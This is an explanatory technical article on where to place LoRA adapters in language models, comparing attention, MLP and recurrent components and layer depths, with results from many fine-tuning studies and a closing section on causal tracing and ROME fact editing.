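*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, compared adapter placements while controlling for adapter size. The company fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with each placement at a range of learning rates and compared prediction error instead of benchmark scores.

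Attention-only adapters at rank 256, with 0.25 billion parameters, did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, with 0.24 billion. (The formulas above give 0.22 and 0.23 billion, and an adapter on the unembedding matrix would account for the difference.) Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results. The company found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and when training Llama on a small reasoning dataset or with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

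Thinking Machines Lab suggests an explanation based on gradients. Let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to token i. In a small amount of fine-tuning, the effect of training on token j on the prediction of token i depends on:

K(i,j) = g_i · g_j

This dot product sums contributions from every trainable weight, so the parts of the model with the most weights usually contribute most. The MLPs hold about 81% of each layer's weights in this model. Attention-only adapters leave out most of the sum, so even in the first steps they learn differently from full fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible, but the company did not test it directly.

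The rank needed depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but later fell behind, and higher-rank adapters kept up for more steps. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, even rank-1 adapters matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning.

The company had expected this result because a reward carries little information. If each answer is marked only right or wrong, the model can learn at most about one bit per answer. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that much information.

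### Measuring an adapter's capacity in bits

Whether an adapter has room depends on how much each parameter can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. If the trained model gives sequence x the probability p(x), the adapter has memorised:

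m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x)) bits

A model that guesses uniformly scores zero, and one that predicts every token with certainty scores 704. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so any score above zero must come from memorising that sequence. Tan, Du and Feng summed m(x) over training sets of several sizes and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity.

The table gives capacity per trainable parameter for adapters on a very small language model with 2.2 million parameters.

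| Matrices trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, rank 8 | 36,864 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| MLP, rank 5 | 38,400 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| All, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| All, rank 16 | 196,608 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |

At nearly equal size, the MLP adapters stored 1.9 times as much as the attention adapters after 16,000 training steps and 1.5 times as much after 256,000. The attention adapters were still improving faster at the end, so part of their disadvantage comes from slower learning rather than lower capacity.

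The gap was larger in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter and attention adapters stored 0.53. At three times the learning rate, the MLP adapters stored about the same amount and the attention adapters stored nothing. These runs were also much shorter, at 16,000 steps. The fourfold difference may therefore reflect how hard the attention adapters were to train more than how much they could hold.

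Tan and colleagues suggest that MLP adapters store more because they change the vector at a position directly. Attention adapters can change it only through attention weights and averages over earlier positions.

Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained adapters with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, while GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, stored about 57 bits at the same accuracy. These figures exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general.

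### Choosing matrices for each model and task

PLoP replaces a fixed rule with a quick measurement. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, start from the observation that training tends to make a matrix respond more strongly to the inputs it was trained on. They compare a matrix's response to its real input z with its response to a random vector z̃ of the same length:

score(W, x) = ‖W z‖ / ‖W z̃‖

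A score near 1 means the matrix responds to the task's text about as strongly as to noise. A higher score suggests that earlier training has already fitted the matrix to this kind of text. PLoP averages the squared ratio over examples and layers for each of the seven matrix types, then puts adapters on the types with the lowest scores, which should have the most left to learn. This requires only running the model on a small batch of examples, without computing gradients.

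For Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics, the key and query projections scored 2.63 and 2.58, and the gate projection scored 1.40. The up, down, value and output projections scored between 0.90 and 1.11. PLoP selected the output, value and down projections, which had the three lowest scores.

Hayou and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and measuring its accuracy on GSM8K. The model scored 65.5% before the reinforcement learning runs, which used rank 16.

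| Matrices adapted | Supervised: parameters | Supervised: accuracy | Reinforcement: parameters | Reinforcement: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, output, down (PLoP) | 27.5 million | 75.2% | 6.9 million | 74.5% |
| Query, key, gate (highest scores) | 27.5 million | 74.6% | 6.9 million | 71.4% |
| Gate, up, down | 44.0 million | 75.0% | 11.0 million | 73.6% |
| Query, key, value | 18.4 million | 69.5% | 4.6 million | 71.5% |
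| All seven | 69.7 million | 73.9% | – | – |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. This makes it hard to tell whether, in supervised training, adapting the matrices PLoP chose works better than adapting the MLP matrices, or even the matrices PLoP ranked last. The evidence is stronger in reinforcement learning, where PLoP's choice scored 3.1 points higher than the opposite choice with the same number of parameters.

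The table's attention-only option leaves out the output projection, so the table doesn't show that attention is a poor place for adapters. PLoP's own choice for this model is two attention matrices and one MLP matrix. Together with the original LoRA ablation and Ruscio and Thompson's test, these results suggest that the query and key matrices are the weak choice on their own, while the value and output projections may be good places to train.

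An even narrower placement can work. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, estimated how large a gradient each possible adapter would receive at the start of training. In both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was unusually large for one down projection near the bottom of the model. In Qwen3-8B, this one matrix out of 252 accounted for 15% to 18% of the estimated total. They then trained a single adapter there, a method they call DomLoRA.

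| Adapters on Llama 3.1 8B | Parameters | Average on six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.0 |
| All matrices | 167.8 million | 58.2 |
| PLoP's choice | 65.0 million | 57.9 |
| One down projection | 1.2 million | 61.8 |

The single adapter scored 3.6 points higher than ordinary LoRA, but mostly because ordinary LoRA lowered the model's original score by 2.8 points. The single adapter raised it by only 0.8. On a second set of benchmarks for mathematics, code and conversation, both methods raised the average, from 59.7 to 62.6 with ordinary LoRA and to 64.2 with the single adapter.

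In a separate comparison on Llama, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between attention-only and MLP-only adapters, which averaged 60.2 and 60.1. The main experiments used one learning rate for every placement, so they don't show how well each would perform with its own best learning rate.

### How the ranking can reverse

Learning rate can change results more than any placement difference reported here. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), ordinary LoRA's average score rose from 54.22 to 90.75 as the learning rate increased from 0.000001 to 0.0005. Some LoRA variants were clearly better at low learning rates, but their advantage shrank as ordinary LoRA approached its best setting. Comparing placements at a single learning rate could be misleading for the same reason. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for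 full fine-tuning, so using the full fine-tuning rate for both would understate LoRA's performance.

Giving attention and MLP adapters the same number of parameters can introduce a different problem, because the attention adapters then need about twice the rank. Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that LoRA was stable at low ranks in their reinforcement learning runs but failed abruptly at higher ones. Under those conditions, attention adapters might fail because of their rank, even if attention is a good place to train.

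The amount of training data matters because a small dataset may fit in either kind of adapter. If the capacities of 2.03 bits per parameter for attention and 3.06 for the MLP carried over to an 8B model with 32 layers, rank-8 attention adapters would hold about 14 million bits and MLP adapters about 43 million. A dataset that required storing 5 million bits would fit in either, but one that required 30 million would fit only in the MLP adapters. These numbers are only illustrative because the capacities come from a tiny model with a different kind of MLP.

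The task can also reverse the ranking. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) covers image models that add up updates for eight separate tasks. In the smallest model, attention-only adapters scored 73.95 and MLP-only adapters scored 69.19. Combined updates can interfere with each other, so this result may be related to the finding that training attention causes less forgetting.

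Results also conflict on which MLP matrix to adapt. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), adapting only the up projection gave the best balance between safety and reasoning, and adapting only the down projection was noticeably worse. DomLoRA puts its single adapter on a down projection, but in one carefully chosen layer, whereas the safety experiments adapted one type of matrix at a time.

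In mixture-of-experts models, adapting the MLP can mean adapting all the experts or only some of them. *HELLoRA* (2026) describes a method that adapts attention, the gate and only the most heavily used experts in each layer. Removing the attention adapters caused the largest drop in accuracy. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from attention adapters in its mixture-of-experts model, but it had put an adapter on every expert, which left less for attention adapters to contribute.

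### Models that mix attention with recurrence

Some newer models replace part of their attention with recurrent components. A recurrent component keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it at each token, rather than attending to every earlier token. Processing long texts therefore takes less computation, and engineers can put adapters in the recurrent components as well as in attention and the MLP.

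In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared placements in two such hybrids, training rank-16 adapters on 2,000 GSM8K problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B is sequential, with 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B is parallel. In each of its 36 blocks, attention and a recurrent component read the same input, and the block adds their outputs. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points.

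| Part adapted | Qwen3.5-0.8B (sequential) | Falcon-H1-0.5B (parallel) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +10.2 | +17.2 |
| MLP | +8.6 | +12.5 |
| Recurrent component | −14.8 | +8.6 |
| Attention and MLP | −14.8 | +10.9 |
| Recurrent component and MLP | −9.4 | +12.5 |
| All | +7.8 | +12.1 |

Attention-only adapters did best in both models, even though they had the fewest parameters. In Qwen, however, they led MLP adapters by only 1.6 points, which is two to four problems on a test of 128 to 256. The experiment also used only one random seed and one learning rate.

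Borobia and colleagues attribute the different effects of adapting the recurrent components to differences in how the two models are structured. In the sequential model, changing a recurrent layer alters the input to the attention layers that follow, while in the parallel model it doesn't alter the input to attention in the same block. But changing the MLPs also alters the input to every layer above them, and adapting the MLPs helped Qwen. They tested only one model of each kind, so many other differences between the models could explain the results.

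The drop in Qwen's GSM8K score when attention and MLP were adapted together is also strange, since adapting each alone helped, and so did adapting everything. Scores on the other three benchmarks, which are all multiple choice, stayed close to normal. Only GSM8K required the model to write out a solution, so the adapters may have disrupted how it writes answers more than its ability to do arithmetic.

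Adapters on the recurrent projections did not cause the same harm in a larger Qwen hybrid. *Auto-Features* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B to find mentions of car features in text. Accuracy was 64.54% with adapters on every component and 64.49% without adapters on the recurrent projections. Leaving those out reduced the number of trainable parameters by 30%.

### What placement says about information flow

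A result from Tan and colleagues makes it hard to conclude from the success of MLP adapters that most of the information a model uses passes through its MLPs. They repeated their memory test on a frozen model with random weights, which had never learned to route information. They had to add one trainable number to scale the logits, because an untrained model's logits are too small to make any token likely.

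After 64,000 steps, the attention adapters stored 2.30 bits per parameter on the random model, compared with 1.75 on the pretrained one. The MLP adapters stored no more than 7% extra on the random model, so their lead over the attention adapters shrank from 65% to around 30%. At least part of the MLP's advantage must therefore come from the structure of the layer, not from anything the model learned about where to send information.

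Storage capacity is unlikely to be the full explanation either. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention adapters learned more slowly even with very little data and in reinforcement learning. Its MATH run could supply at most 320,000 bits, while rank-1 adapters on attention alone would have about 850,000 parameters, so the adapters should rarely have run out of capacity. The gradient explanation fits these cases better, but it too depends on how many weights each part has, not on how much information passes through it.

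A part can also be essential to the model but a bad place for an adapter. Borobia and colleagues had earlier found that removing the recurrent component from hybrid models multiplied perplexity by about 35,000, compared with 82 for removing attention. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the recurrent component was the worst single part to adapt.

An adapter's effect also spreads beyond the matrices it changes. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* used adapters only on the query, key and value projections. It measured the effect of intervening on the output of each attention and MLP block, and found that the frozen MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect on predictions.

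Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, separated the stages at which an adapter acts. For each document, they trained a separate set of MLP adapters on questions and answers about it. When the model had no access to the document, the adapters raised its score for overlap with the correct answer by 13 to 21 points out of 100.

The model then received a small part of the document's stored attention keys and values. Results were usually best when the adapters were off while the model read the document and on while it answered. The adapters seem to have worked mainly by supplying remembered content during the answer, and they were usually less useful when they also changed how the model encoded the document.

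## Layer depth: which layers fine-tuning changes and which it needs to change

After choosing which matrices to adapt, an engineer still has to choose which layers to adapt them in. Training fewer layers takes less compute and may do less damage to other abilities, but findings differ on whether to train layers near the input, in the middle or near the output.

The choice involves a trade-off. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer l write an extra vector δ to the residual stream. With w_k for what a later layer k wrote before the change and w′_k for what it writes afterwards, the final stream changes by:

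change in r(L) = δ + Σ_k>l (w′_k − w_k)

If l is the last layer, the sum is empty, and δ passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding to affect the token scores. An update there can use only what earlier layers have already computed, and no later attention layer can carry its effect to other positions. An update in an early layer can improve the input to every later layer, but those layers may also amplify it, cancel it or respond to it in ways that harm other tasks.

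Adding random noise to a layer's output gives a rough idea of how later layers respond to changes. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this to one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time. Noise 1% as large as the output grew relative to the stream when added at an early layer and shrank when added at a middle or late one. Noise of 0.01% grew when added at any of the three layers shown (1, 12 and 24). Jing and colleagues suggest that only the larger disturbances engage the model's non-linear parts, such as normalisation and softmax, which pull the stream back towards its usual path. Rounding could also contribute to the difference, because 0.01% is below the precision of 16-bit formats.

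*Chaos in reason* (2026) also reports that a disturbance grows rapidly in the first few layers, then plateaus, and declines in the last layers. In the plateau, though, its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, so small and large disturbances showed no sign of behaving differently. Neither experiment used a trained update. Training produces updates in directions that later layers respond to usefully, so an early update may have much more effect than random noise of the same size.

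### Tuning the top layers of BERT

The idea that only the top layers need training comes largely from work on BERT and RoBERTa, earlier transformers with 12 or 24 layers that researchers mostly used to classify text. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the embeddings and lower layers and fine-tuned the rest. The table shows results on three tasks for the 12-layer BERT, averaged over five runs. RTE, like MultiNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical.

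| Layers trained, besides the output layer | MultiNLI | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 84.2 | 67.6 | 58.3 |
| Top 3 | 82.0 | 62.3 | 47.5 |
| None | 56.4 | 57.5 | 29.4 |

Training only 3 to 5 of 12 layers, or 6 to 7 of 24, gave at least 90% of the score from training all layers on every task except CoLA. The 24-layer models scored slightly higher on sentiment classification when 12 to 16 of their lower layers were frozen.

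The 90% figure somewhat overstates how well training only some layers works, because it includes the score a model would get by guessing. On RTE, a yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%. Training the top three layers kept 92% of the score from full fine-tuning but only 70% of the margin over guessing. These tasks also need just one label per text. If the pretrained model already represents what the label depends on, a few late layers can learn to read it out, but training only those layers may not be enough for writing a long solution.

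### Whether change near the output comes from the model or the gradients

Researchers had also noticed that BERT's later layers change most during fine-tuning. This could mean that later layers are the natural place to adapt, or just that they receive larger gradients because they are closer to the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested both explanations with 240 training runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

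For each run, Billa recorded the activations for 290 inputs at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning. Billa compared the two sets mainly by Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, and fitted a line through the seven distances. A positive slope means that the activations changed more in layers nearer the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods, including runs with LoRA and runs on recurrent models.

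To remove the effect of gradient size, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step:

‖ΔW_l‖ / ‖W_l‖ = 0.001 for every layer l

This keeps the direction of each update but makes all layers change by the same proportion. The table gives the slopes for models trained to predict the next token. In a sequential layer, as in the models described so far, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, while in a parallel layer attention and the MLP read the same stream.

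| Model | Layer design | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In these small models, the sequential designs kept more of the slope when all layers took equal steps. In larger models the order reversed (0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B), so layer design alone doesn't explain the difference. The training objective also mattered. Among models that read left to right, equal steps removed the positive slope in six of eight cases with contrastive objectives, which train a model to give related texts similar vectors. Billa attributes this to early layers whose gradients were close to zero, so that forcing them to move as far as the others mostly amplified noise.

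Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, including gradient size. But a positive slope under equal steps is weak evidence that late layers have a special role. The stream at layer 12 contains the changed output of all 12 layers, so the total difference can grow with depth even if every layer changes by the same amount.

In a smaller experiment, Billa tested whether the layers that change most are good places for adapters. Billa compared adapters in those layers, in randomly chosen layers and in all layers, adjusting the rank to keep the number of parameters about the same. On BERT's original task of filling in missing words, adapting the layers that changed most did worse than adapting random ones (a final loss of 2.440 versus 2.305), and adapting all layers did best (2.257). In Mamba, a recurrent model, adapting the layers that changed most beat adapting random ones in five of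 six comparisons, but adapting all layers still gave the lowest average loss on each objective.

The number of layers needed also varied. Billa unfroze layers starting from the output end and measured how many each model needed to come within 5% of the full fine-tuning loss. Mamba needed 2 of 24 layers for next-token prediction, BERT needed 6 of 12 to fill in missing words, and both needed every layer for a contrastive objective.

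### Instruction tuning and the middle layers

Instruction tuning, which Billa's runs did not include, trains a model on example requests and answers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied it in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and in Mistral 7B. Like Billa, they found the largest changes near the output. In one fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

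Yet the late layers were a poor place to put adapters. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal groups of layers and trained LoRA adapters in selected groups, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. For each model, the table compares adapters in every layer with the best choice of groups they report.

| Model | GSM8K, all layers | GSM8K, selected layers | Selected layers, counting from the input |
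|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | Second fifth |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | Second to fourth fifths |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | Second and third fifths |

The 13B model scored 22% when only the fifth of its layers nearest the input was adapted. The 1B model scored 13.5% when only the fifth nearest the output was adapted, compared with 19% when all layers were. Zhao and colleagues also divided the 13B model's layers into tenths for ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first tenth to 47.7% for the fifth tenth, then fell to 38.2% for the last.

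The decline towards the output is the clearest part of the pattern. The advantage over adapting all layers is less certain, because the best group of layers differs between models and some of the gain may come from picking the best of several scores. Keeping the parameter count constant also means that adapters on a small group of layers have higher rank, so the comparison varies rank as well as depth.

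Zhao and colleagues argue that new information overwrites old features in the top layers but coexists with them in the middle layers. Their test of this found only small differences. Perplexity on text from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, was 13.60 after training the middle layers, 13.72 after training the top layers and 13.76 after training all layers. Swapping groups of layers between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 13B model changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in the cases they describe, which is too little to show where the model stores what it learned.

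### The Layer Card

A method that could predict the best layers for a particular model would avoid having to train every combination. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose the Layer Card, a record of each layer's training signal, cost and performance. Their theory uses three quantities:

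- **Projected residual norm**, or resnorm, estimates how much of the model's error an adapter in that layer could correct.
- **Activation energy** is the average squared size of the features that the adapter receives.
- **Coupling** measures how strongly the effect of adapting one layer depends on adapting others.

They estimate resnorm by dividing the size of the adapter's gradient by the typical size of its input:

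resnorm(l) = average ‖gradient for layer l's adapter‖ / √(average ‖input to the adapter‖²)

In GPT-2, resnorm fell steadily with depth while activation energy rose. Early layers therefore seem able to correct more of the error, but their weak features make the correction hard to learn. A case with one trainable weight θ per layer shows why. Let λ be the activation energy and c the size of the initial gradient, so that the loss is:

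loss = ½ λθ² − cθ + constant

The loss is lowest at θ = c/λ, where it has fallen by c²/(2λ). The table compares an early layer and a late one after ten steps of simple gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gradient, c | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Activation energy, λ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resnorm, c/√λ | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Best value of θ | 10 | 0.8 |
| Largest possible fall in loss | 0.50 | 0.32 |
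| Fall after ten steps | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The early layer could reduce the loss more, but after ten steps it has achieved only a tenth of its possible reduction, while the late layer has achieved nearly all of its own. Adam would even out the step sizes, but the early layer's weight would still have to move 12.5 times as far. Noise is also a bigger problem in the early layer, where the same error in estimating c adds 100 times as much expected loss, because this added loss is proportional to 1/λ.

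Coupling gives a reason to spread adapters over depth. If two layers can make the same correction, adapting both achieves less than their separate gains suggest. Let ρ be the strength of coupling among the chosen layers, between 0 and 1. Near the starting point, where a quadratic function approximates the loss, Xu and colleagues prove that:

joint gain ≥ (sum of the separate gains) / (1 + ρ)

If the separate gains are 0.3 each, the joint gain is at least 0.40 when ρ is 0.5 and at least 0.55 when ρ is 0.1. If coupling weakens with distance, the guaranteed gain is larger for layers that are far apart. These are only lower bounds, so neighbouring layers could still do better in practice.

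Xu and colleagues tested LoRA in four layers of two GPT-2 models on three tasks that turn structured data into sentences. Layers with intermediate resnorm scored highest in four of the six comparisons, and evenly spaced layers scored highest in the other two. The layers with the lowest resnorm, near the output, always did worst.

They then tried fine-tuning five layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B. In the table, "near the input" means the five layers with the highest resnorm and "near the output" means the five with the lowest. HellaSwag tests commonsense completion of a passage, and SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems.

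| Layers adapted | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: HellaSwag | Qwen: SVAMP | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: HellaSwag | Llama: SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five near the input | 75.8 | 79.4 | 53.7 | 7.9 | 87.6 | 5.0 |
| Five in the middle | 70.0 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 8.8 | 88.5 | 7.0 |
| Five near the output | 61.3 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 8.0 | 85.0 | 10.7 |
| Five evenly spaced | 68.4 | 79.1 | 54.3 | 8.6 | 88.3 | 8.7 |
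| All layers | 70.4 | 89.3 | 59.3 | 20.2 | 92.3 | 39.3 |

Across four tasks, now including MathQA, adapting five layers near Qwen's output made training 55% to 75% faster than adapting all layers but lowered scores by 9.6% to 16.8%. Adapting five layers near the input made training 32% to 45% faster, with scores ranging from 11.1% lower to 7.8% higher.

Adapters near the output are faster to train because the program computes gradients backwards from the output and can stop at the lowest layer it has to update. If that layer is near the output, the program skips most of the backward pass and can discard most intermediate activations. In the smaller GPT-2 model, adapters near the output trained in about a third less time and used 56% less peak memory than equally large ones near the input.

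Llama scored at most 10.7 on the SVAMP word problems with five layers adapted, wherever they were, and 39.3 with all layers adapted. The number of adapted layers mattered far more here than their position. The table omits the untuned models, so it doesn't show how much of Qwen's performance came from the adapters.

Making a Layer Card for GPT-2 takes about 1.35 seconds, while LoRA fine-tuning takes roughly 20,000 seconds. Resnorm alone does not identify the best layers, so Xu and colleagues use results from earlier tasks to choose a range of resnorm. They expect this to work only when the layers rank similarly on the new task. They also found that raw gradients were unreliable. On GSM8K, Qwen's gradients were largest in the intermediate layers, but adapting the early layers worked best. *Aletheia* (2026) nevertheless selects the half of the layers with the largest gradients, which makes training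 15% to 28% faster.

### Restraining the lower layers to protect existing knowledge

The Layer Card measures training cost and performance on the new task, but not forgetting. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) try to reduce forgetting by letting the upper layers change more than the lower ones.

They started with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to some of the prompt's token embeddings, restored one clean activation at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. In Llama 2 7B, restoring lower layers helped most. In versions fine-tuned for mathematics or code, the effect moved to higher layers. They concluded that lower layers hold general knowledge and higher layers hold what fine-tuning adds. But the noise enters before the first layer, so restoring a low layer can repair a token before most of the network has used it.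 Lower layers could therefore look important even if the knowledge were stored elsewhere.

L2-LoRA adapts every layer but adds a penalty for large updates:

total loss = task loss + η Σ_l s_l ‖ΔW_l‖²

The constant η sets the overall strength of the penalty. The factor s_l is 1 in the lowest third of the layers and a smaller constant, τ, in the top third. Across the middle third, with u rising from 0 to 1, it falls as:

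s_l = τ + (1 − τ)(1 − u)³

This fixed schedule replaces the causal-tracing scores, so the experiments test a general rule about depth more than the map itself.

Llama 7B scored 65.6% on a commonsense test after training on related questions with L2-LoRA, compared with 61.3% after training with ordinary LoRA. Its MMLU score fell from 29.8% to 28.3% with L2-LoRA and to 23.1% with ordinary LoRA, but the 23.1% comes from another paper. In a second experiment that began with the same training data, ordinary LoRA scored 25.7% on MMLU, which halves L2-LoRA's advantage. After two further training tasks, L2-LoRA scored 23.6% and ordinary LoRA 23.3%, both no better than guessing among MMLU's four options.

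The method also raised Llama 2 7B's GSM8K accuracy from 60.6% with ordinary LoRA to 65.3%, close to the 66.5% from full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues do not report a version with the same penalty in every layer, so the benefit might come from restraining updates in general.

Their experiment with frozen layers better isolates the effect of depth. They trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics, unfreezing layers starting from either the first or the last, and tested it on MMLU and on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems.

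| Layers trained | From the input: MMLU | From the input: AddSub | From the output: MMLU | From the output: AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training from the output end taught the model more and left MMLU almost unchanged. The experiment did not include a group of middle layers, so it doesn't conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results.

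Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, also found that protecting the lower layers helps, but for a different reason. They trained a model on invented biographies, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Even at the end of the new training, retraining on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half to 96%, so the model had kept the facts. The changes in its activations seemed to begin in the bottom layers and spread upwards. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

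Zheng and colleagues attribute forgetting to the bottom layers, while Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the top ones. Both could contribute. In Zhu, Gong and colleagues' multimodal model, forgetting was worst when training changed the late layers along with the earlier ones. Training the early layers may change what reaches the late ones, and training the late layers may also change how that input affects the output.

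### How the best depth varies with the model, task and goal

The studies agree that activations usually change most near the output, and that this is a poor guide to where to put adapters. They disagree about the best depth, even on similar tasks. On short arithmetic problems, Llama 2 7B learned more from training near the output than near the input in both L2-LoRA's freezing experiment and the Layer Card tests. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B did 14.6 points better with training near the input, and OLMo 2 7B did best with training in the second fifth of its layers. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* reports that, on Chinese instruction data, adapters in the first 12 of 36 layers gave lower perplexity than adapters in the last 12, though selecting layers by calibration beat both.

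The kind of output may explain part of the disagreement. Top-layer training worked well for BERT, which had to give one label per text, but worst for GPT-2, which had to write sentences. A late adapter can change the token the model is about to produce, but it can do little to change the information that later tokens draw on. This fits the experiments that removed whole layers, where skipping late layers at earlier tokens hardly affected later tokens.

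Reinforcement learning adds further exceptions. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found the largest changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B around layer 12, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. In models that reason about images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that freezing the late layers removed the benefit of reinforcement learning, while freezing the early layers gave better results than training every layer.

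Training only the first and last few layers can also help. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, reinforcement learning with adapters in every layer lowered Nemotron-4B's score on APPS, a programming benchmark, from 8.8% to 6.3%. With adapters in only the first two and last two layers, the score was 10.1%. The experiment did not test four middle layers, so the improvement may come from changing less of the model rather than from which layers were trained. DeepSeek-7B did better on harder programming problems with adapters in every layer, which raised its score from 0.8% to 1.7%. With adapters in fewer layers, its score stayed at 0.8%.

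## Causal localisation: whether finding the path tells us where to update

A causal map of a model would save a lot of trial and error if it showed which weights to train. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on individual facts and found that knowing which layers carried a fact gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They located the facts with causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, along with a method for rewriting facts.

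### Causal tracing and a one-matrix edit

Causal tracing, which the L2-LoRA study also used, adds noise to some of a prompt's embeddings and restores one clean activation at a time. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise goes on "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The effect of restoring an activation is:

indirect effect = p(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

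Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

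Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the down projection in one of those middle layers. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes as its key k the MLP's hidden features at the subject's last token, averaged over a set of different preceding texts. It then searches for a value v, an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing much else about the subject. The edit is:

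W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For other hidden features h, the edit adds Λ(kᵀC⁻¹h) to the output. The matrix C summarises which features tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps this addition small for typical inputs.

On a large set of false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the true one for 100.0% of edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the model favoured the right answer 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse on paraphrases (87.9%) and much worse on similar subjects (40.4%).

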